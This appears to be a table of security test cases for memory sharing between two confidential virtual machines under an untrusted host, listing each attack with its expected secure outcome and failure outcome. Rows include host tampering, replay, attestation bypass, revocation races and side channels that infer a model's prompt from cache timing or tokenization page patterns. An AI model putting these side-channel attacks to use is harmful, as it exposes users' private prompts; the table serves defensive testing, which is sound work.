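| The host reads a protected page while A changes it | Every byte is 0xff on AMD with ciphertext hiding; a fixed pattern on Intel; a fault on Arm | The host sees the values change |
| The host changes an encrypted message or sends an old one again | The receiver rejects it | The receiver acts on it |
| A verifier receives B's measurement from an unlisted chip, with old firmware or with debugging turned on | The verifier rejects the report | B is accepted |
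| The host replaces B with another machine at the same address | A's request to share with B fails | The new machine gets the region |
| A third machine tries to attach with A and B's sharing identifier | The firmware refuses | The third machine can read the region |
| B writes to a read-only page | B gets a fault | A sees a change |
| B reads the unused part of the last shared page | B finds only zeros | B finds other data |
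| B keeps reading on every core while A revokes access | All reads fail once the command has finished | Any core can still read the region |
| A guesses B's prompt from cache timing | About half the guesses are right | More than 550 of 1,000 are right |
| The host records page use while B tokenizes different texts of equal length | The patterns look the same | The patterns depend on the text |
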